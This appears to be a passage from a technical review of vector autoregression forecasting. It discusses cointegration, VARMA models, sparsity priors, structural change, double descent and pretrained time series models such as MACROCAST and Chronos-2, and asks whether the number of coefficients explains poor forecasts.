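To test accuracy, Dunson hid 30 of the 100 series in each quarter from 2021 to 2025 and estimated them from the other 70 in the same quarter, rather than making forecasts. The average squared error was 0.563, compared with 0.592 for the next-best method, a difference that was not statistically significant. That method used a VAR without a rank restriction, and restricting its coefficients to rank three lowered its error only to 0.584. The low rank helped to keep the system stable, but it remains unclear how much it would improve forecasts.

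### Cointegration as a rank restriction

Many economic series drift without returning to any fixed level, but some drift together. Consumption and income, for example, can both grow indefinitely while the gap between their logarithms stays within a limited range. Economists call such series cointegrated. Cointegration restricts the rank of a VAR, which is easiest to see after rewriting the model in terms of changes:

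Δy(t) = c + Πy(t−1) + Γ₁Δy(t−1) + … + Γₚ₋₁Δy(t−p+1) + e(t)

Here Δ means the change since the previous period, and Π equals A₁ + … + Aₚ minus the identity matrix. If Π is zero, the levels of the series have no effect on their future changes and there is no long-run relationship. The centre of the Minnesota prior also implies that Π is zero. If the series drift but have r stable long-run relationships, Π has rank r.

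In a hypothetical system with two series and one lag, suppose Π has the rows (−0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.1). The second row is minus the first, so the rank is one. When the first series is 2 units above the second, it tends to fall by 0.2 in the next quarter while the second rises by 0.2. The gap closes by 20% a quarter, but neither series tends to return to a particular level.

Cointegration restrictions remove few coefficients. Restricting Π to rank r removes (n − r)² coefficients, all of them from Π. In Litterman's system of seven series and six lags, assuming two long-run relationships would remove 25 of the 294 lag coefficients. The restriction may help forecasts more by fixing the persistence of the shared trends. Least squares tends to underestimate persistence in short samples, so an unrestricted VAR may wrongly forecast a return to past levels.

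Modelling only the changes sets Π to zero. If the series are cointegrated, this discards the tendency of the gap to close, as Chen and Wang point out. In the two-series example, with independent shocks of equal variance and known coefficients, a no-change forecast of each series has a larger expected squared error than a forecast that uses the gap. The difference is about 6% one quarter ahead, 18% eight quarters ahead and 6% forty quarters ahead. It shrinks at long horizons because uncertainty about the shared trend accounts for most of the error in both forecasts. For the gap itself, the difference keeps growing, from 11% to 71% to 100% at the same horizons. Cointegration therefore matters most to someone forecasting a relationship, such as the saving rate, and less to someone forecasting consumption alone.

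The evidence that imposing cointegration improves forecasts in practice is mixed and mostly indirect. Doan and colleagues found that forecasts deteriorated when they tightly imposed a prior that, in effect, rules out long-run relationships. But Bańbura and colleagues found that a loose version of the same prior greatly improved their interest rate forecasts. Stock and Watson removed the trends from most of their series and added no long-run relationships, but their forecasts still beat those of an autoregression two years ahead. Chen and Wang accept that a model of changes alone may forecast short-run movements well. A forecaster who imposes a false long-run relationship also risks predicting a correction that does not happen.

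### Moving-average terms

A VAR may need many lags because it represents the effect of past shocks only through past values of the series. A vector autoregressive moving-average (VARMA) model includes the past shocks directly. For a single series, the simplest example is

y(t) = e(t) − 0.8e(t−1)

To write the moving-average model y(t) = e(t) − 0.8e(t−1) as an autoregression, we replace e(t−1) with y(t−1) + 0.8e(t−2), then replace e(t−2), and so on. The result has infinitely many lags, with coefficients −0.8, −0.64, −0.51, .... The tenth coefficient is still larger than 0.1 in absolute value, so an autoregression needs ten or more lags to closely approximate a model with one moving-average coefficient. With 20 series, a VARMA model with one autoregressive lag and one moving-average lag has 800 coefficients, while a VAR with ten lags has 4,000.

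Moving-average terms also arise when a forecaster leaves series out. If 50 series follow a VAR and the forecaster observes only five, those five generally follow a VARMA model. A small VAR may therefore need more lags than a large one.

VARMA models have remained rare because they are hard to estimate. The past shocks are unobserved and depend on the coefficients, so a single least-squares regression cannot estimate the model. The likelihood, which measures how well each set of coefficients explains the data, can have several peaks. Different coefficients can also describe the same behaviour. For example, y(t) = 0.5y(t−1) + e(t) − 0.5e(t−1) is the same as y(t) = e(t), and so is the version with 0.3 in place of both 0.5s. Paulin and Elvira (2026), in *Scalable estimation of VARMA models*, report that standard software is often unreliable beyond about ten series.

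They propose a faster method that searches only among stable models, cuts off the infinite autoregression at a long lag, and shrinks the coefficients with a prior. In simulations with 10 to 40 series, its forecast errors were close to those of forecasts made with the true model. With 40 series, the standard method's forecasts diverged. On data for retail demand, weather and air quality, the new method matched or beat ordinary and Bayesian VARs. None of these datasets is a short macroeconomic sample, so it is unclear whether the gains would carry over to one.

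### Is economic data sparse or dense?

Statisticians call a prediction problem sparse if a few predictors matter and the rest have coefficients of zero, and dense if many predictors each matter a little. The lasso suits sparse problems. Ridge regression suits dense ones, and so do factor models, because a factor combines all the series. If an index is the average of 50 series and inflation responds to it with a coefficient of 0.5, each series has a coefficient of 0.01 in the inflation equation. A method designed to find a few large coefficients would probably miss all 50.

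Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021), in *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, tried to let the data decide. In their model, each coefficient is

- zero with probability 1 − q
- a draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ²γ² with probability q

A small q means a sparse model, and a small γ² means strong shrinkage of the coefficients that remain. Earlier methods usually fixed one of the two, which largely decided the answer in advance. Giannone and colleagues estimated both. They treated all values of q as equally likely beforehand, and also all values of the share of variation that the predictors explain, which for k standardised predictors is

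R² = qkγ²/(qkγ² + 1)

Suppose there are 100 predictors and R² is one half, so that qkγ² = 1. The standard deviation of the nonzero coefficients is then 0.45σ if five are expected to be nonzero and 0.1σ if all 100 are. The prior does not favour either case.

Giannone and colleagues applied the model to six well-known datasets, covering US economic activity, growth across countries, the return on US shares over safe assets, differences in returns between shares, crime rates in US states, and court rulings on government seizures of property. Only the crime data clearly favoured a very small set of predictors. In the other five, larger values of q with stronger shrinkage were more likely. The data were also much less informative about which predictors to include than about how many. They called the apparent success of small models an "illusion of sparsity," since a method that must choose a few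 predictors will always find some.

Two checks support their result. In all six applications, the model forecast better out of sample than sparse models did. In simulations with 100 predictors and 200 observations, it generally recovered the true share of nonzero coefficients, but it tended to find too few when the predictors explained very little. The lasso greatly underestimated the number of nonzero coefficients when all 100 predictors mattered.

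*The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity* (2020) replied to an earlier version of the study. Fava and Lopes re-estimated the model on five of the six datasets and found that it often included predictors with coefficients very close to zero. In the share-return data, it included one predictor 46% of the time even though the coefficient was about equally likely to be positive or negative. It included another predictor, whose coefficient was clearly different from zero, only 53% of the time.

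They also added two series of random numbers to each dataset. The model almost always excluded them in the crime data, but included them 12% and 21% of the time in the US economic activity data, and it did even worse in some other datasets. When they replaced the normal prior with one that allows more large coefficients, the model selected fewer predictors. They concluded that the prior could be producing the dense result.

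This is a serious objection to counting the nonzero coefficients, but a weaker one to the forecasts. Including a useless predictor does little harm if its coefficient is close to zero. Samples of this size also cannot distinguish a tiny effect from no effect. For one standardised predictor and a shock variance of 1, a 5% test would need almost 20,000 observations to have an 80% chance of detecting a coefficient of 0.02. A forecaster needs to know whether the useful coefficients stand out clearly from the rest. Giannone and colleagues cite work by Abadie and Kasy, who found that selection does well when the useful coefficients stand out and ridge regression does better when the effects vary smoothly in size. The earlier example of twenty regressors showed the same pattern.

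None of the six datasets involves a VAR, in which some coefficients are much easier to predict in advance than others. *Forecasting macroeconomic data with Bayesian VARs* (2022) compares several priors in VARs with two lags. Under every prior, many series clearly depended on their own last value, and few other effects were clear. The coefficients on other series were fairly uncertain under Minnesota priors, while under the other priors only a few of them mattered. A VAR can therefore be dense in the coefficients on each series' own first lag and look sparse in the rest, and how sparse it looks depends on the prior as well as the data.

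## Is the number of coefficients the real cause of bad forecasts?

Zero restrictions, shrinkage and common factors all limit how freely the data can set the coefficients of a VAR, and all three usually improve its forecasts. This is consistent with too many free coefficients having made the forecasts bad, but the remedies also change other things. The Minnesota prior, for instance, makes a VAR's forecasts more like those of a random walk, which might help even with few coefficients to estimate.

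### The early comparison by Fair

Later writers arguing against unrestricted VARs most often cite Fair's *An Analysis of the Accuracy of Four Macroeconometric Models* (1979), which included an unrestricted VAR among the four models. According to Ramos, in *VAR Priors*, the comparison showed that such VARs can produce forecast errors four times greater than those of conventional models.

This figure is hard to interpret because Ramos does not say which series or horizon it covers, or whether it refers to squared errors. The word "can" also suggests an extreme case more than a typical one.

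A fourfold error is also too large for the number of coefficients to explain easily. Under the exact formula for independent Gaussian regressors, an equation estimated from 100 quarters of data would need about 93 coefficients for its one-quarter-ahead RMSE to be four times that of a forecaster who knew the true coefficients. If the fourfold figure refers to squared errors, it would need about 74. Sims's US equations had 24 lag coefficients and about 104 usable quarters, which implies an RMSE only about 15% higher. Persistent series and long horizons can make the loss much larger than this, but a fourfold error would still suggest that something else was wrong.

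Comparing a VAR with a conventional model cannot isolate the effect of the number of coefficients, because the two also differ in their variables and equations. Litterman's test avoids these differences by comparing the same VAR with and without a prior. Even in that test, the formula accounted for only part of the improvement in the forecasts of output growth.

### When the economy shifts

A model with no estimation error can still forecast badly if the economy changes after the forecaster estimates the model. Suppose a quarterly series has an average of 2 and a coefficient of 0.8 on its own last value, and the forecaster knows both numbers exactly. The average then shifts to 4, but the forecaster does not notice. When the series stands at 4, the model predicts 3.6 for the next quarter and 2.3 eight quarters ahead, because its forecasts return toward the old average. A forecast of no change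 would be right on average.

The table shows the expected squared errors eight quarters ahead, once the series has settled around its new average.

| Forecast | No shift | Average shifts by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model with the old coefficients | 2.70 | 5.47 |
| No change | 4.62 | 4.62 |

In this example, the no-change forecast is better at every horizon if the shift is larger than the standard deviation of the series, which is about 1.67. The model has only two coefficients and the forecaster knew both, so reducing their number would not have helped.

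Clements and Hendry (2008) make this argument for VARs in *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change*. They criticise analyses of forecasting that assume an unchanging economy, because these ignore the cause of some of the most dramatic forecasting failures. They show that a VAR in changes can forecast better than a model that pulls the series back toward their long-run relationships. If those relationships have shifted, the pull is in the wrong direction. The Minnesota prior is centred on a random walk, so it would also weaken a mistaken pull toward an old average.

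If old data were the main problem, dropping them should improve forecasts, but the shorter samples that Doan and colleagues and Carriero and colleagues tried gave mixed results.

One reason may be that extra coefficients add more forecast error when the sample is shorter. By the exact formula, estimating 25 coefficients raises the RMSE by about 9% with 160 quarters of data and 32% with 60. With seven coefficients, the increases are 2% and 7%. A forecaster with a small model can therefore discard old data with little loss of accuracy, while one with a large unrestricted model has to choose between outdated data and imprecise estimates. Structural change and a large number of coefficients worsen each other's effects, so it is hard to say how much of a poor forecast is due to either.

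### Does the random-walk prior correct a faulty model?

Ramos argues that the Minnesota prior succeeds because it happens to offset common faults in VARs, not because it is realistic. He supports this with three theoretical cases: coefficients that change over time, shocks correlated across periods, and an irrelevant variable that follows a random walk.

The case of changing coefficients is the most convincing. If the true coefficient is now 0.95 but the estimate from older data is 1.05, the forecast eight quarters ahead is 148% of the current value when it should be 66%. Setting the coefficient to 1 reduces the forecast to 100%. Ramos accepts that this restriction can do harm when the estimate is below 1, but argues that the harm is less serious because the error does not explode.

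Changing coefficients also make the estimates less precise. Ramos cites a 1973 result by Rosenberg, in which least squares had five times the variance of an efficient method when the coefficients varied randomly. The usual formulas understated the variance by a factor of at least 20. If anything similar happened in Litterman's data, each unnecessary coefficient would have added much more forecast error than σ²/T implies. This might explain why the prior improved his forecasts by more than expected.

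For correlated shocks, Ramos uses an example in which the true coefficient on a series' last value is 0.15 and the shocks are strongly correlated. Without the other variable in his example, the model is

y(t) = 0.15y(t−1) + u(t), where u(t) = 0.8u(t−1) + e(t)

Substituting for u(t) gives

y(t) = 0.95y(t−1) − 0.12y(t−2) + e(t)

A forecaster who includes only one lag will get an estimate of about 0.85 from a long sample. That estimate gives an expected squared error 1.5% above the minimum, compared with 5.2% for a one-lag coefficient of 0.95 and 9.8% for a random walk. Ramos concludes that the prior improves the forecast because its value of 1 is closer to 0.95 than the least-squares estimate is, but 0.95 is the best coefficient only in combination with the −0.12 on the second lag.

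If the behaviour of the data does not change, least squares gives the best linear one-period forecast from the variables in the model once the sample is long enough, even if the model is wrong. A prior can improve on that forecast only when the sample is too short for precise estimates, so correlated shocks do not separately explain the prior's success.

Adding an irrelevant random walk to a VAR can harm its forecasts, but the harm still comes from estimating a coefficient the model did not need, which is what critics of unrestricted VARs complain about. Suppose a forecaster includes a drifting series that has no effect on the variable of interest. The true coefficient is zero, but the estimate will not be exactly zero because the sample is finite. The forecast will therefore drift with the series, and the error can become large if the series wanders far from its past values. Setting the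 coefficient to zero removes this spurious drift.

Changing coefficients are therefore the only real alternative to estimation error as an explanation for bad forecasts. Diebold also observed that shrinkage in almost any direction improves forecasts. This is evidence against the idea that the prior works mainly by correcting one particular fault, since its centre should then matter a great deal. The observation is easier to explain if the benefit comes from reducing estimation error. Ramos may still be right that the prior's success does not show it to be realistic.

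### A VAR with changing coefficients

If changing coefficients are the problem, allowing for them should improve the forecasts. Sims's redesigned nine-series model provides a test of this. It let coefficients and shock sizes change, and it made unusually large shocks more likely than a normal distribution would. Sims compared it with a version that had none of these features.

The table shows the flexible model's RMSE divided by the simpler model's, for forecasts of 1988 to early 1992. Sims had chosen the flexible model's settings using data up to 1987, while the simpler model's settings came from data up to 1992. This gave the simpler model an advantage.

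| Series | 1 quarter ahead | 4 quarters ahead | 8 quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNP deflator | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Commodity prices | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Business investment | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Real GNP | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| Value of the dollar | 1.02 | 1.12 | 1.32 |
| Unemployment | 1.16 | 1.46 | 1.78 |

The price deflator forecasts were far more accurate, but the unemployment forecasts were much worse. The period contains only 17 quarters, so it provides very few independent two-year forecasts. Sims thought the very accurate deflator forecasts were probably luck, and that the poor unemployment forecasts might be chance as well. Over the full period from 1949, the flexible model was still much better for the deflator, while the differences for unemployment were small up to a year ahead.

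The flexible model also fitted the data far better. The gain in likelihood, or how probable the model makes the observed data, was about what a 30% change in every equation's RMSE would produce, but the actual differences in RMSE were mostly much smaller. Sims concluded that much of the gain came from describing the changing size of the forecast errors more accurately, which improves the margins of error more than the forecasts themselves. Because he introduced all the new features together, the comparison does not show how much of the improvement for prices came from letting the coefficients change.

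The result is evidence against judging a model by its number of coefficients. The flexible version forecast prices much better than the simpler one and was not generally worse for other series, even though it has far more coefficients. With five lags of nine series and a constant, each equation has 46 coefficients and the system has 414. In the simpler version these stay the same over time. In the flexible one they can change in each of the 171 quarters from 1949 to early 1992, which makes about 71,000 values.

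It could do so because the prior tightly controlled how the coefficients moved. The variance of a coefficient's change in one quarter was only about 1% of its initial prior variance. Sims chose only eleven settings to fit the data, and suggested that eleven was probably the right number for judging how much overfitting had occurred. That is right for the search over settings, but the coefficients also respond to the data and so contain estimation error. The effective number of coefficients, which accounts for the strength of the prior, is a better guide to that error than either 11 or 71,000.

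More recent work has asked why VAR coefficients seem to change at all. Amir-Ahmadi, Mlikota and Stevanović (2025), in *Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions*, show that they can do so even when the structure of the economy is constant, if economic relationships are not linear. Suppose the true relationship is

y(t) = 0.9y(t−1) − 0.1y(t−1)² + e(t)

We can rewrite this as a linear equation with a coefficient of 0.9 − 0.1y(t−1). The coefficient is 0.8 when the last value was 1 and 0.5 when it was 4, so a forecaster using a linear model would see the coefficient change even though the rule stays the same.

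Amir-Ahmadi and colleagues theorize that the same few economic shocks cause all the coefficients to change, and they tie the changes to a small number of common factors. The usual method instead lets every coefficient follow its own random walk, which means 21 random walks for a VAR with three series, two lags and constants. They report better forecasts than both the usual method and a VAR with constant coefficients. Allowing for change therefore helped more when they limited how the coefficients could change, as one would expect if estimation error matters too.

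### A small unrestricted VAR against a larger Bayesian one

If the number of coefficients matters most, a very small unrestricted VAR should forecast reasonably well. *Do DSGE Models Forecast More Accurately Out-of-Sample than VAR Models?* (Gürkaynak, Kısacıkoğlu and Rossi, 2013) compares such a VAR with a larger Bayesian one. The small VAR contains US output growth, inflation and the interest rate, with at most two lags. The Bayesian VAR has seven series and a prior that pulls it toward random walks.

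Their benchmark was a structural model by Smets and Wouters, a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model. The equations in such models come from the decisions of households and firms that plan ahead. All the models forecast 1992 to 2007 using 20 years of data at a time, as published at the time of each forecast. The table shows RMSEs relative to those of the structural model.

| Series | Quarters ahead | Small VAR | Bayesian VAR | Autoregression | No change |
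|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth | 1 | 1.09 | 1.50 | 0.94 | 1.06 |
| Output growth | 4 | 1.46 | 1.31 | 1.15 | 1.43 |
| Output growth | 8 | 1.59 | 1.11 | 1.06 | 1.45 |
| Inflation | 1 | 1.12 | 2.66 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Inflation | 4 | 1.09 | 1.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Inflation | 8 | 1.37 | 1.56 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Interest rate | 1 | 1.15 | 8.99 | 1.02 | 0.93 |
| Interest rate | 4 | 1.01 | 2.68 | 1.13 | 0.98 |
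| Interest rate | 8 | 1.12 | 1.72 | 1.22 | 1.01 |

The small VAR was more accurate than the Bayesian one for inflation and the interest rate at every horizon. Gürkaynak and colleagues concluded that large Bayesian VARs appear over-parameterized and make poor benchmarks. The result for output growth is less clear. The Bayesian VAR was more accurate at four quarters ahead and from six to eight. When they used all the earlier data instead of 20 years at a time, the Bayesian VAR was more accurate at every horizon beyond one quarter.

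The number of coefficients does not explain the size of the Bayesian VAR's errors. A seven-series VAR with two lags has 15 coefficients per equation. According to the exact formula, estimating them from 80 quarters without a prior should raise the RMSE by about 11%, and using four lags would raise it by about 26%. Yet the Bayesian VAR's error for the interest rate one quarter ahead was almost ten times that of a no-change forecast.

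Gürkaynak and colleagues also suggest that the prior may be at fault, because a random walk is a poor forecast of output growth. They propose shrinking toward a constant average instead. The prior could explain some of the error in the output growth forecasts, but not in the interest rate forecasts, because a random walk was one of the best forecasts of the interest rate. A prior that pulled strongly toward a random walk would have improved those forecasts. Something else about how they specified or estimated the model probably caused such large errors, so their result is weak evidence about Bayesian VARs in general. Koop found that Bayesian VARs with about 20 series generally forecast better than small ones, as did Bańbura and colleagues.

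Having few coefficients was clearly not enough to make the small VAR forecast well. It had at most seven per equation, which should raise the RMSE by only about 5%. But two years ahead, its error for output growth was 59% larger than the structural model's, and worse than that of a forecast of no change. A simple autoregression beat the VAR at every horizon for both output growth and inflation.

Changes in the economy may be part of the reason. The models' relative accuracy varied a great deal over the period. For output growth, the small VAR was about as good as the structural model or better until the mid-1990s, and significantly worse afterwards. For inflation, it mostly improved relative to the structural model over time. The period was also unusually calm, and much of the remaining movement was unpredictable, so all the models had difficulty.

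The comparison also changes both the number of series and the estimation method. Gürkaynak and colleagues acknowledge that a small Bayesian VAR might have done better than their large one. Testing the effect of the coefficient count alone would require comparing a small and a large VAR with priors chosen in the same way.

### More coefficients than observations

Statisticians have found a more basic problem with counting coefficients, a pattern they call double descent. Forecast error rises sharply as the number of coefficients approaches the number of observations, but it can fall again if the forecaster keeps adding more.

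Once there are more coefficients than observations, the forecaster needs a rule for choosing among the sets that fit perfectly. Suppose there is a single observation, in which two regressors both equal 1 and the outcome is 2. Any two coefficients that sum to 2 fit it, including 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 5 and −3. The minimum-norm rule picks the pair with the smallest sum of squares, which is 1 and 1. In general, the minimum-norm coefficients are

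b = X′(XX′)⁻¹y

If the regressors in the next observation are 1 and 0, the minimum-norm coefficients give a forecast of 1, while coefficients of 5 and −3 give 5. Choosing small coefficients avoids extreme forecasts when the regressors stop moving together.

Belkin, Hsu and Xu, who proved the formula for fewer coefficients than observations, also derived one for more. With k regressors and T observations, where k is at least T + 2, the expected squared forecast error is

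B(1 − T/k) + s²(1 + T/(k − T − 1))

Here B is the sum of the squared true coefficients on the included regressors, and s² is the variance of everything the model leaves out, including the shock. The first term is the part of the true effects that the minimum-norm rule loses. The second contains the estimation error, which falls as k rises further above T.

Suppose a regression has 1,000 independent regressors, each with a variance of 1 and a small effect. The squared coefficients sum to 4, the shock variance is 1, and the sample has 100 observations.

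| Regressors included | Expected squared forecast error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 |
| 20 | 6.17 |
| 50 | 9.70 |
| 90 | 51.0 |
| 110 | 55.3 |
| 200 | 8.84 |
| 500 | 5.35 |
| 1,000 | 4.71 |

The model with all 1,000 regressors has the smallest error, though it is only 6% better than ignoring the regressors altogether. A forecaster who tried only the models in the first few rows would wrongly conclude that every added regressor does harm.

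The peak comes from combinations of regressors that barely varied in the sample. With 1,000 regressors, the sample still contains only 100 independent combinations, but all of them varied a lot. The minimum-norm rule estimates their effects and sets those of the other 900 combinations to zero. Without a penalty, the effective number of coefficients is 100 whether there are 100 regressors or 1,000, so even this improved count does not explain the difference in accuracy.

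The minimum-norm rule is also a form of shrinkage, the limit of ridge regression as the penalty approaches zero. Ridge regression with the best penalty would do at least as well in every row of the table. Its error would never exceed 5.00, because a very strong penalty amounts to leaving out all the regressors. The peak is therefore due as much to too little shrinkage as to too many coefficients.

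These results do not transfer directly to VARs, whose regressors are not independent from one period to the next. The minimum-norm rule also shrinks large effects as well as small ones. With 1,000 independent regressors and 100 observations, each estimate is on average a tenth of the true coefficient. A coefficient of 0.9 on a series' own last value would shrink to 0.09, which would ruin forecasts of a persistent series. A forecaster could instead choose the coefficients closest to a random walk that fit the data, which would keep the centre of the Minnesota prior.

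Macroeconomic tests show the rising part of the curve. Bańbura and colleagues tested an unrestricted seven-series VAR with 92 coefficients per equation and only 120 months of data, and it forecast very badly. Their 131-series model had far more coefficients than it needed to fit the data perfectly, yet it forecast well. But it used a tight prior, so it does not show that the error would fall again without deliberate shrinkage.

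### Forecasting models trained on other series

Some recent forecasting models, known as time series foundation models, have millions of parameters, far more than any VAR that economists use. They are neural networks trained on large collections of series. Chen and Wang explain that such a model can forecast a new series from its observed history without re-estimating any parameters, which they call zero-shot forecasting.

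A VAR estimates every coefficient from a short sample of one economy's data, whereas a pretrained model learns its parameters from other data and uses the short sample only as an input to a fixed forecasting rule. The ratio of a pretrained model's parameters to months of US data is therefore no guide to its estimation error. The relevant sample is the whole training collection, and the main risk is that the series in it behave differently from the one being forecast. Chen and Wang accordingly treat parameter count, the number of series and the length of the history separately.

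The model in *MACROCAST* has about one million parameters. Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar first trained it on about ten million artificial series, with trends, cycles, sudden jumps, spikes and other patterns. At each step, they cut a series at a random point and adjusted the parameters to improve the forecast of what followed. This training took about 28 hours on one graphics processor.

They then adapted the model to macroeconomic data separately at each forecast date. They estimated factor models, Bayesian VARs and autoregressions on the data available at the time, and used these models to simulate artificial histories of the economy. They also made histories by joining blocks of the actual data. This produced 2,100 artificial panels for each date, each 400 months long. Apart from the assumptions of the models that produced them, these panels contain no more information about the economy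 than the original data. Training on them took about nine minutes.

This procedure also avoids a problem that affects tests of other pretrained models. Recent training data may include the outcomes a model has to forecast, or revised figures published after the forecast date.

The test covered 123 monthly US series from August 1999 to December 2024, leaving out forecasts for the first half of 2020. The table gives the median RMSE across the series, relative to an autoregression with one lag. Chronos-2, a pretrained model with 120 million parameters, received no extra training on macroeconomic data.

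| Model | 1 month ahead | 3 months ahead | 6 months ahead | 12 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian VAR | 0.991 | 1.017 | 1.013 | 1.029 |
| Factor model | 0.979 | 1.004 | 1.005 | 1.007 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.996 |
| *MACROCAST* | 0.971 | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.995 |

The new model was best or tied for best in every column, but the typical differences were small. It was more consistent than the others. Twelve months ahead, it beat the autoregression for about 75% of the series, compared with 17% for the Bayesian VAR.

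The differences for individual series were sometimes much larger. One month ahead, the new model's RMSE for employment was 25% below the autoregression's, compared with 15% for the Bayesian VAR. For the federal funds rate, the new model's RMSE was 14% below the autoregression's, while the Bayesian VAR's and the factor model's were both more than 55% above it. The Bayesian VAR was better for unemployment, with an RMSE 19% below the autoregression's, compared with 4% for the new model.

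The number of coefficients cannot fully explain why the older methods did worse. The factor model has only a few coefficients in each forecasting equation, but it also failed to beat the autoregression for the typical series beyond one month. The pretrained models may have an advantage because they can represent nonlinear patterns and sudden changes. *MACROCAST* cites a 2026 comparison by Guerron-Quintana and colleagues in which Chronos-2 beat a Bayesian VAR on average, with the largest advantage during crises, when linear relationships tend to break down.

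The same comparison also provides evidence that overfitting matters. When Guerron-Quintana and colleagues trained Chronos-2 further on a short macroeconomic sample, its forecasts became less accurate for most series and horizons, which they attributed to overfitting. The model's 120 million parameters had not caused this problem when they were estimated only from a large and varied collection of series.
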